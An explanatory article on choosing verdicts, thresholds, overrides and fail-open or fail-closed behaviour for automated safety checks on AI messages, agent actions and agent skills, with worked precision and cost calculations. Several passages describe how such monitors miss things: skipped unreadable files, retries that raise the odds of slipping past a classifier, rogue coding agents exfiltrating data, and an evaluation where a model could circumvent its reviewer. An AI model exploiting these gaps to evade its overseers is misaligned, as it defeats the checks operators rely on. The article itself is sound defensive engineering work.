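# Allow, warn or block: setting verdicts and thresholds for automated AI safety checks, and reading a clean result

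## What an automated safety check measures and reports

An automated safety check, or scanner, is a program that inspects what passes into or out of an AI system for signs of harm and reports a result. The system's operator turns that result into a verdict, commonly allow, warn or block. Some systems call these pass, review and reject. Operators rely on automated checks because people cannot read everything that passes through, and those who try soon stop paying attention.

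Automated safety checks examine three main kinds of item. The oldest is the message, either a user's request to a language model or the model's reply. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, describes a model that rates text and images in thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence.

Checks can also inspect actions. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other software on a user's behalf. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask its user before each risky step, but users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second model judges shell commands and web requests before they run, unless a rule already allows them. Reading files and editing inside the project don't need this check. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto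 mode the default for everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans without a default of their own, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Third-party add-ons are the newest kind of material that automated safety checks examine. One example is the agent skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A malicious skill can use the agent's access to steal passwords. In February 2026, ClawHub, the skill marketplace of the agent platform OpenClaw, began sending every published skill to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). A language model at VirusTotal examines what the skill's code and instructions do.

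### From item to action

OpenAI's guide uses a single frame from a war film as an example. The moderation model scores the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more suspicious item. The model also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, and the score at which the answer changes from no to yes is called the threshold. The model flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence, so only the violence score reached its threshold. The guide does not give the thresholds.

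The check scores and flags the picture, but the service using it decides what to do next. Given the same score and flag, a film archive might publish the picture, a news site might put it behind a warning, and a children's service might withhold it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

Score, threshold, verdict and action are separate steps because each can change without the others. OpenAI keeps upgrading its model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration, so an image that scores below a threshold now could exceed it next year. A developer can also change the threshold without changing the model. The action taken on a verdict is a separate choice. OpenClaw chose to keep skills with the verdict "suspicious" available with a warning, while another marketplace might withhold them until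 someone had reviewed them.

A score can be read as a probability only if someone has calibrated it against known cases. Without calibration, a violence score of 0.86 does not mean that 86 of every 100 images with that score are violent. A high score also doesn't always mean that something is harmful. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 real skills for dangerous constructs, and a threshold of 25 flagged 1.75% of them. When the researchers read the top-scoring skills, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and software for testing a network's defences, which need the same constructs as an attack.

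A low score can also mean that the check did not assess the item. OpenAI's model does not assess images for harassment, and it returns 0 in that category if a developer sends only an image. A program that reads only the score will record a clean result, meaning a completed check that found no reason to warn or block. It should record an indeterminate result, meaning that the check failed, timed out, could not read the item or does not cover it. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists "Pending" and "Error" as separate statuses from "Pass" on ClawHub's pages.

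### Four counts and the rates they give

A hypothetical company scans 10,000 agent skills a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the check has one threshold, and "flagged" covers both warn and block.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
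| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Five rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are harmful before any check: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the check lets through: 10 of 100, or 10%. One minus the miss rate is the sensitivity, which many papers call recall.
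- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the check flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%. One minus this is the specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 90 of 585, or about 15%.
- Residual risk is the probability that an item is harmful although the check came back clean: 10 of 9,415, or about 0.1%.

The miss rate is calculated from the table's row of harmful items, and the false-alarm rate from its row of harmless ones. Precision and residual risk are each calculated from a column, which combines both rows, so they depend on how many harmful items arrived as well as on the check. In this example, the check catches 90% of harmful skills, but about 85% of its alarms are false. People often confuse the two kinds of measure and assume that a check that catches 90% of harmful skills is also right in 90% of its alarms.

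Accuracy, the share of all items that a check sorts correctly, is a poor guide to how well the check works. The company's check sorts 9,495 of 10,000 skills correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A program that allowed everything would score 99% while catching no harmful skills. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that when harmless records dominate, the many correct negatives keep accuracy high even if the check misses substantial risk.

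### What moving the threshold can do

Suppose the company decides that missing ten harmful skills a month is too many and lowers its threshold. The check might now catch 97 of the 100. But harmful and harmless skills overlap in their scores, so more harmless ones also score above the threshold. If 15% of them do, the check produces 1,485 false alarms a month and precision falls to 6%. If the company raises the threshold instead, false alarms might fall to 1% of harmless skills, or 99 a month. Precision would then rise to 43%, but the check would miss 25 harmful skills.

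Each threshold gives one miss rate and one false-alarm rate, which together are its operating point. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates. Lowering it can only add flagged items, so misses fall or stay the same while false alarms rise or stay the same. Raising it does the reverse. To improve both, the check must get better at scoring harmful items above harmless ones. For example, a check that caught 95 of the 100 harmful skills and flagged 2% of the harmless ones would have 5 misses and 198 false alarms, fewer of each than the original check.

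Claude Code's classifier shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses on real data. Its fast first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the full pipeline. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The second stage does more than shift the threshold, because it adds new reasoning. But it could not have lowered the miss rate, because it only sees what the first stage flagged.

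### Why the same check looks different elsewhere

Precision follows from three numbers. With sensitivity s, false-alarm rate q and base rate π:

precision = (s × π) / (s × π + q × (1 − π))

For the company this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. The calculation is easier with odds. Before the check, the odds that a skill is harmful are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, s/q, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 99, so a flagged skill is much more likely to be harmful than an unchecked one, but is still probably harmless.

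*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent re-offending, calculates the likelihood ratio (the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate) needed for half of all alarms to be right at a range of base rates. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must reach 99. With a catch rate of 90%, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely, and the invented 1% falls within their range. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%, which excludes any malicious skills the researchers did not confirm. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the network company Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills planted in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry at the time. With its two error rates unchanged, the company's check would perform as follows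 on 10,000 skills at each of these base rates and at an even split.

| Base rate | Harmful | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 16 | 14 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Developers often test a check on a set that is half harmful, as in the last row. The 95% they measure is correct for that set but will not hold in a marketplace. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a similar drop for one detector run on pools of data named after US economic announcements. The detector's precision was 0.91 in a pool where 82% of the records were positive and 0.18 in one where 10.5% were. Carrying over the average precision from the two pools with the highest shares of positives would have given an estimate of 0.955 for the 10.5% pool. The formula above, using that pool's base rate,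 predicted 0.177, and the measured value was 0.183.

A check can stay precise as attacks become rarer if it raises fewer false alarms or runs only where attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical case of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%. The paper also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up more of the traffic. Claude Code's rules have a similar effect when they let routine file edits skip the classifier, but the classifier then can't catch any harmful edits among them.

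*MalSkills* (2026) measured precision in the field by running a detector over a large collection of real skills. Its researchers examined all 620 skills that the detector flagged and confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%. Their review covers only the flagged column of the two-by-two table, so it doesn't give a miss rate, the share of malicious skills that came back clean.

### StepShield: two checks at the same base rate

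*StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of catching a coding agent that goes rogue, for instance by copying out data or widening its own permissions. The main test used 216 runs that language models had written for the purpose, 108 rogue and 108 clean. Two of the checks were a pattern matcher, which compares each step with 847 fixed text patterns, and a judge, which is a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) that reads each proposed step in context before the agent carries it out.

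The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and falsely flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. The pattern matcher caught 86.1% and falsely flagged 77.8%. The judge made fewer errors of both kinds, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

Half of the test runs were rogue, so Felicia and colleagues recalculated precision for a base rate of 8.1%. At that rate, the judge's precision is about 0.60 and the pattern matcher's is 0.089. The same calculation gives about 0.94 and 0.53 for the even split. The pattern matcher's precision is barely above the base rate, so picking runs at random for review would find rogue ones almost as often. Its recall of 86% also overstates how well it works, because a rogue run counts as caught if the check fires at any step, and the pattern matcher fired on average five steps before anything had gone wrong.

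The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the full dataset, 639 of 7,935. The researchers call it realistic, but it comes from how they composed the data, not from observed deployments. If 1% of runs were rogue, as at the invented company, the judge's precision would be about 15%, almost the same as that of the company's own check. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as the judge instead, caught fewer rogue runs (88%) with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, which would put precision close to one half at the same 1% share. That rate comes from one false alarm in 108 clean runs, which is too few runs to tell 0.9% from 3%.

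The judge did much worse on a larger set from the same project. On 1,278 paired runs, it caught 62% of the rogue ones and falsely flagged 36.4% of the clean ones, while the pattern matcher falsely flagged only 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the clean runs in the larger one came from the templates they had used to develop the patterns. They think this made those runs too easy for the pattern matcher and too hard for the judge. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is less obvious, since the judge does not use the patterns. At an 8.1% base rate, the larger set's rates give the judge a precision of about 13% instead of 60%. Reviewers would then get nearly seven false alarms for every real one, ten times as many as the headline figures imply.

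## Choosing the verdicts and the action each one triggers

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with flagged items. The invented company's check flags 495 harmless skills a month. Each mistake delays a user by a few seconds if a flag only adds a banner, but if a flag removes the skill, someone loses a tool they needed. The company therefore has to choose its verdicts and actions before it can work out its thresholds.

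### How many verdicts, and what the middle one does

A check needs at least two verdicts, and a third is useful only if it leads to a different action. A software build, for instance, can only continue or fail. Cisco's open-source skill scanner grades its findings from low to critical, but a team that runs it during a build has to choose the lowest grade that fails the build. The example in Cisco's *Quick Start* sets that threshold at high.

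A middle verdict makes sense when somebody can find out what the check could not. JFrog sells companies software for storing and scanning the packages their developers install. Its *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines suspicious behaviour as behaviour that could be malicious or benign, depending on context the scanner doesn't have. Its example is a skill that tells an agent to install another, unverified skill from GitHub. This could be a way to smuggle in malware or how the skill is meant to work. A colleague who knows why the team wanted the skill can often tell which.

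Other schemes use the middle verdict for different problems. Claude's scanning of skills and plugins, available to organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, returns pass, warn or fail. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, "warn" means that Claude could not fully verify the item. ClawHub's *Skylv Hermes Agent Integration*, the page for a skill built around the open-source agent Hermes, describes the skill as "not clearly malicious" but with too few limits on its scheduled jobs and remote installers. These problems call for different responses, but a user who sees only "warning" cannot tell whether to ask a colleague, check the source or restrict what the skill can do.

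Cisco's DefenseClaw applies an organisation's policy whenever someone installs a skill or other add-on. Cisco's *Scanner policies* gives DefenseClaw's default rules, which appear below beside the other schemes.

| Scheme | Lowest verdict | Middle verdict | Highest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude skill scanning | Pass: installs with no message | Warn: usable once the user acknowledges a banner | Fail: blocked unless an authorised colleague allows it |
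| ClawHub | Benign: approved automatically | Suspicious: available with a warning | Malicious: no downloads |
| JFrog's scanner | Safe: no finding | Suspicious: high-severity finding, customer sets the action | Malicious: critical finding, customer sets the action |
| DefenseClaw | No findings: allow | Medium severity: warn | High or critical severity: block |

Suppose the invented company blocks the 120 highest-scoring of its 585 flagged skills, of which 60 are harmful, and gives the other 465 a middle verdict. Of those 465, 30 are harmful and 435 are harmless. If the company leaves them usable behind a warning, the risk passes to its users, who can install any of the 30. If it holds them for review, the risk stays with the company. None of the 30 can run until a reviewer releases it, but the 435 harmless skills have to wait too. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 78 hours a month.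 If the company can't spare those hours, the queue grows and the held skills are in practice blocked.

Checks on an agent's actions often hold the action and ask the user to review it. In the default mode that Nous Research's *Security* describes for Hermes, a second language model approves low-risk commands, denies clearly dangerous ones and refers uncertain ones to the user. Nothing runs until the user decides, but users tend to approve almost everything. This kind of hold also requires a user who is there to respond. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a task when the company's model Astra appears to exceed its authority. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

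JFrog also lets customers record a violation without stopping anything, which it calls a dry run. A dry run offers no protection, but it lets customers see how often a new rule would fire before they enforce it.

### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

A service that answers questions can also use a middle verdict that has a less capable model answer. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it considers capable of giving real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but a malicious user gets less help than Fable 5 could have given. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to build the same fallback into their own applications, using the earlier Opus 4.8.

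The fallback model must be safe enough for the requests it receives, because the verdict still lets them through. A skill marketplace could apply the same idea by running a suspicious skill without network access or stored passwords.

Users may prefer to decide for themselves what happens to a flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a setting that turns automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it to a weaker model. But an attacker can also edit and retry. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, including biology requests, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

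Anthropic first planned to have its models give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Only the system card, the technical document published with a model, mentioned this. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and switched to a visible fallback. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning when they have triggered the check. But legitimate users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best work, so they may rely on it and have no reason to report a false alarm.

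### What the verdict depends on besides the score

Two findings can have the same score and deserve different verdicts. Severity is how much harm would follow if the finding were right, and confidence is how likely it is to be right. ClawHub's skill audit page *Hermes Installer* lists them separately, with one medium-severity finding at 81% confidence and another at 91%. A finding of stolen passwords at 30% confidence could justify holding the skill, while a finding of a badly worded trigger phrase at 95% confidence may justify only a note.

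DefenseClaw's rules receive a confidence figure from the scanner, but the default rules use only severity. They block on a critical finding whether the confidence is 30% or 95%. This makes the rules easy to explain, but it also means they block on weak evidence. An operator who wants to use confidence has to check that it is calibrated, so that about 81% of the findings scored at 81% are correct.

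Reversibility matters because an operator can tolerate more mistakes if they can be undone. Claude Code's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Sometimes the command alone doesn't show whether it will do damage. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes not yet saved to the project's history, so it does no damage if there are none. Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current state before it judges such a command. Hermes skips its dangerous-command checks when the agent runs in certain isolated containers, on the reasoning that a destructive command there can't harm the host machine. But an agent in a container with network access can still send out any data inside it, so this reasoning applies less well to theft than to deletion.

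Trust in the source can also change the verdict. In Hermes, for example, the scanner file *Skills Guard* compares a skill's files with a list of known dangerous patterns and gives each match a severity. Any critical match makes the skill "dangerous". If there are none, any high-severity match makes it "caution". The install policy is then based on both this verdict and the skill's source.

| Source | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
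|---|---|---|---|
| Built in (ships with Hermes) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted (skill collections of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA) | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Community (everything else) | Allow | Block | Block |
| Created by the agent itself | Allow | Allow | Ask |

A skill that uses "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights, gets "caution". Hermes installs it if it comes from NVIDIA and blocks it if it comes from an unknown developer. A skill that downloads a script and runs it immediately gets "dangerous", and Hermes blocks it even if it comes from NVIDIA. The first row has little practical effect because Hermes never scans its built-in skills. The last row applies only if the user turns on a setting that is off by default. With that setting on, the agent receives "ask" as an error and can try again without the flagged content.

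Medium and low findings never change the verdict, however many there are, so a skill can be labeled "safe" even if it makes a file writable by every user on the machine. The comment at the top of the source file describes a stricter rule, under which any finding blocks a community skill, so anyone who relied on it would misjudge what Hermes installs.

Cisco's *Scan Policies* recommends a strict preset for skills from outside, a balanced one for everyday use and a permissive one for trusted internal skills. These presets change how sensitive the scan is, whereas Hermes runs the same scan on every source it checks and changes only the action. If trust turns out to be misplaced, for instance because someone has broken into a trusted developer's account, Hermes's scan report still lists the finding that the policy let through, but a permissive scan may never have produced it. Cisco's approach,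 on the other hand, spares reviewers a long list of findings that nobody intends to act on.

Rules that combine severity and trust can also leave gaps or overlap. DefenseClaw lets an organisation accept findings up to a set severity from a named signer, such as medium for its engineers and high for its security team. The simplified rules that Cisco publishes don't cover low-severity findings, and anything without a matching rule is blocked. A low finding from an unknown signer would therefore be blocked, while a medium one would get a warning. This case may not arise under the default settings in Cisco's *Skill scanner*, which report only findings of medium severity and above. A medium finding signed by the engineers matches both the warning rule and the trust rule, so the policy also needs an order of precedence. Writing out every combination in a table like Hermes's, and testing each cell,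 catches both problems. Cisco keeps a test for each scenario and asks for a new one with every new rule.

### When the check returns no result

A scheme with only allow, warn and block still has to handle indeterminate results. When a check has no valid result, the scheme can fail open, which lets the item through, or fail closed, which stops it. Many programs fail open because nobody chose between the two. *Skills Guard* skips any file that it can't decode as text and any file type outside a fixed list. It treats some program files, such as those ending in ".exe", as critical findings, but it skips zip archives, which are on neither list. If it finds nothing in the rest of the skill, it reports "clean scan, no threats detected".

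Suppose the invented company's check can't read 200 of the 10,000 skills each month. If the failures are random, failing open looks reasonable, because it lets through about 2 harmful skills, while failing closed would stop 198 harmless ones. But attackers can make their skills hard to read on purpose. If they did this with 20 of the 100 harmful skills, failing open would let all 20 through. The check would miss another 8 of the remaining 80, for a total of 28 misses instead of 10.

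Failing closed is most disruptive when the whole scanner breaks down. The company receives about 330 skills a day, and a day's outage would stop all of them. Staff who can't work will look for a way around the check. A sensible design therefore treats an outage differently from a failed scan of one item. If one scan fails, the system can retry it and, if it fails again, hold the item for a person. For an outage, the operator needs to decide in advance what to do, such as continuing to accept updates from trusted sources and holding everything else.

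Real systems often fail open at some points and closed at others. Hermes installs skills that contain unreadable files, but it refuses a command if it can't parse the quotation marks. It also denies a command if the user doesn't answer an approval request within five minutes. According to Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no usable answer, and it shows a different message from the one for an action judged unsafe. The separate message is useful because the user can fix a missing answer by trying again, while an action judged unsafe needs a second look.

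Cisco's skill scanner treats unreadable content as evidence of risk. It calculates an analyzability score, which measures how much of a skill it could inspect, and Cisco's *FAQ* explains that executable and opaque files lower the score. The operator sets the scores that separate low, medium and higher risk, which are 90 and 70 in Cisco's example. A skill can therefore pass with one unreadable icon, but not if it consists mostly of unreadable code.

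Items that the check doesn't cover also need a rule. Claude's skill scanning leaves out skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, skills that users create with Claude, skills shared through a connected MCP server (MCP is a standard for linking models to outside tools) and the servers themselves. It also doesn't run for organisations with certain encryption, data-retention or health-privacy arrangements. Members see no banner on a skill that passed or on one that was never scanned. CNOE's *Skill scanner pipeline*, from an open-source project for building software platforms, records "unscanned" as a separate status from "passed" and "flagged", so an operator can find the unscanned skills and decide what to do with them.

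### Who may override a verdict, and for how long

Any check that sometimes blocks harmless items needs an override to release them. An override can do more damage than the false alarm it corrects, so the operator has to decide who may grant one, what it covers and when it expires.

In Claude's skill scanning, the person who uploaded a blocked skill can't release it unless they own the organisation's account or have a role that manages its skills. Someone with that permission can select "Allow anyway" for a skill with a fail or a warning. The approval covers only that version, and Claude scans the next one afresh. The approval doesn't expire, but an authorised person can revoke it. Approving a skill also removes the warning banner for everyone with access to it, including people who might have judged the skill differently.

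Limiting an override to one version guards against a harmless skill that turns malicious in an update. But scanners improve, and a later scan may find something in a file that hasn't changed. ClawHub rescans every active skill daily, partly for this reason. Anthropic describes scans only when someone uploads or edits a skill, and uploading an unchanged skill returns the earlier result. If an operator rescans, an override should lapse when the new scan finds something that the person who granted the override had not seen.

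Hermes lets users install a community skill despite a "caution" verdict by adding "--force" to the command, but Nous Research's *Skills System* tells them to review the skill first. The option cannot override a "dangerous" verdict on a community or trusted skill. When a command needs approval, the user can grant it once, for the session or always. Choosing "always" approves far more than the command on the screen, because Hermes stores a pattern, such as the delete command "rm", and runs matching commands without asking in every later session. If the user deletes the pattern from the list, a session that is already running can keep applying it until a restart.

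Hermes can also look through past approvals and suggest patterns to add to this list. It never suggests recursive deletes, administrator commands or several other kinds of destructive command, however often the user has approved them. Frequent approval doesn't show that the next such command will be harmless, especially if the user has stopped reading the prompts.

The item under inspection should not be able to grant itself an exception. Claude Code's classifier ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's own settings, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that permit its own attack. *Skills Guard* is less strict and lets a skill's author include a file listing paths for the scanner to ignore. This avoids false alarms from development notes, and the list can't exclude the main instruction file, but the scanner doesn't confirm that the excluded files are only notes.

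### Actions that no approval can release

Operators block a few actions outright, with no option to approve them. Hermes blocks commands that would wipe the root of the file system or overwrite a physical disk, even if the user has turned off every other check. An absolute block makes sense when a mistake would be catastrophic and people rarely have a legitimate need for the action. Someone who does need to wipe a disk can do it outside the agent.

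Claude Code's soft-deny rules block destructive actions, but an exception in the settings or a specific instruction from the user can override them. For example, "force-push this branch" permits Claude to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a project's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against sending data or secrets to outsiders, have no exceptions, so to carry out a blocked action the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

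Hard-deny rules have no exceptions, but the classifier may still fail to recognise an action they cover, because it is a language model that reads the rules as prose. Claude Code also has permission rules that match commands before they reach the classifier, and Anthropic recommends these for actions that must never run. Exact patterns have limits too. Nous Research warns that its own deny rules don't catch renamed programs or commands hidden in scripts, and it recommends operating-system permissions and isolation where containment matters.

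### Handing control back after repeated blocks

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval prompts.

Repeated blocks can mean that the classifier is wrong. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the company. Repeated blocks can also mean that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty 98% of the time. Real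 attempts resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower. Still, the limit of three does much more to stop a persistent agent than the limit of twenty, which mainly catches blocks scattered among permitted actions.

OpenAI tests how its models behave after such a refusal. In its evaluation of Astra, the model could stop, find a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a weak configuration to get around the reviewer, and the last two counted as failures. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the review. Other agents might, so the scheme should also limit retries. It needs a version for sessions with nobody present, too. In scheduled jobs, Hermes by default denies dangerous commands immediately instead of waiting for an answer.

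### Treating "cannot rule out" as a positive

In the approaches described so far, the operator acts only after the check finds something. An operator can also restrict an item until the evidence shows that it is safe enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, now GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements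 and monitored all uses of the model as an agent.

At that point the evidence did not settle whether Astra had reached the level. Suppose a developer puts the chance at 30%. A rule that restricts work only on confirmation, for example at 90%, would let it continue as before, but a rule that restricts work unless the chance is below 5% would not. OpenAI did not publish such a probability, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt was enough to trigger the restrictions.

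OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and had experts test the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protections and, in separate work, gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have worked on a Critical model for 25 days without the restrictions it announced on 7 August.

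One confirmed case doesn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile, because that also depends on how often it restricts models that later turn out to be below the level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, though it attributes some of the delay, a two-week pause in some training, to an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also expects its safeguards to slow or stop some users' legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, and it limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

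Anthropic made a similar tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later version of the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research. Most of the earlier fallbacks therefore involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But the alternative to the broad block was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months.

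This way of assigning the burden of proof works best where the possible harm is severe, the restriction is reversible and further tests could settle the question. It also needs the operator to state what level of risk counts as ruling out harm, because no test brings the probability to zero. Of the invented company's 9,415 clean skills, 10 (0.106%) are harmful. If the company required a risk below 0.1% and had no other evidence to tell those skills apart, it could not release any of them.

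## Deriving the thresholds from the costs of error

An operator can calculate where its verdicts should change once it has assigned a loss to each kind of mistake. For an item with a given probability of being harmful, it works out the average loss from allowing, reviewing and blocking, and chooses the option with the lowest.

### What each verdict costs

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, given what the check found. Allowing a harmful item causes a loss L, blocking a harmless one costs B, and a review costs c. The reviewer catches a share s of harmful items and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones. (In the first section, s was the check's own catch rate. Here it is the reviewer's.)

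| Verdict | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| Allow | pL |
| Block | (1 − p)B |
| Review | c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB |

The last row adds the cost of the review to the cost of the reviewer's two possible mistakes, releasing a harmful item and blocking a harmless one.

An operator without reviewers only has to compare the first two rows. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B is less than pL, and collecting the terms in p gives a single threshold:

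block if p > B / (L + B)

With reviewers there are two comparisons to make. Reviewing is cheaper than allowing when c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB is less than pL. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

review if p > (c + fB) / (sL + fB)

Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − p)B is less than c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB. Solving for p again gives the upper threshold:

block if p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − s)L + (1 − f)B)

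Suppose the invented company measures costs in units of five minutes of staff time. A ten-minute review uses 2 units. Blocking a harmless skill uses 20, because a colleague loses 100 minutes working around it. Letting in a harmful one uses 1,000, or about 83 hours of changing passwords and repairing damage. The reviewers catch 90% of harmful skills and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones.

Without reviewers, the company should block any skill with a probability of harm above 20/1,020, or about 2%. With reviewers, it should allow skills below 3/901, or 0.33%, block those above 17/119, or 14.3%, and send the rest to review. Reviewers therefore see some skills that the company would otherwise have allowed and many that it would have blocked.

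In the previous section, the company blocked its 120 highest-scoring skills, gave the next 465 a middle verdict and allowed the other 9,415. The table shows what each group would cost per month under each verdict, with the cheapest in bold.

| Skills | Share harmful | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 highest-scoring | 50% | 60,000 | 6,300 | **1,200** |
| Next 465 | 6.5% | 30,000 | **4,365** | 8,700 |
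| Remaining 9,415 | 0.11% | **10,000** | 29,235 | 188,100 |

The company was right to review the 465 skills instead of blocking them, because reviewing saves 4,335 units a month, or about 360 hours, after subtracting the time the reviews take.

Reviewers who are short of time should start with the cases where a review has the largest expected saving, which are not necessarily those with the highest scores. A review saves most at the single threshold of 2%, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. It saves 14.7 units there, 9.3 at 6.5%, and almost nothing at 14%, where blocking has an expected cost only slightly higher than a review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that, in general, choosing cases by expected saving gives the lowest expected cost when the number of reviews is limited.

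### When reviewers seldom catch anything

Now suppose the reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful skills, as in the study described in the section on handling the middle verdict, and wrongly block 3% of harmless ones. The lower threshold rises to 2.6/136.6, or 1.90%, and the upper one falls to 17.4/883.4, or 1.97%. Hardly any skills will fall between them, and reviewing one that does saves at most 0.08 units, or less than half a minute of staff time.

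If the company kept sending the same 465 skills to these reviewers, the group would cost about 27,100 units a month, compared with 8,700 if it blocked them all. The reviewers would release 26 of the 30 harmful skills, so the middle verdict would have much the same effect as allowing the skills after a delay.

A short test shows whether a middle verdict is worth having at all. The lower threshold is below the upper one only if

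c < (s − f) × LB / (L + B)

For the company, LB/(L + B) is 19.6, so a review that costs 2 is worthwhile only if s exceeds f by more than 10.2 percentage points. The difference is 10.6 points for the weak reviewers and 85 for the good ones. LB/(L + B) is always less than B, so a review that costs as much as wrongly blocking the item is never worthwhile.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, test first or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two. In a skill marketplace, reviewing a skill corresponds to testing, and blocking it corresponds to treating.

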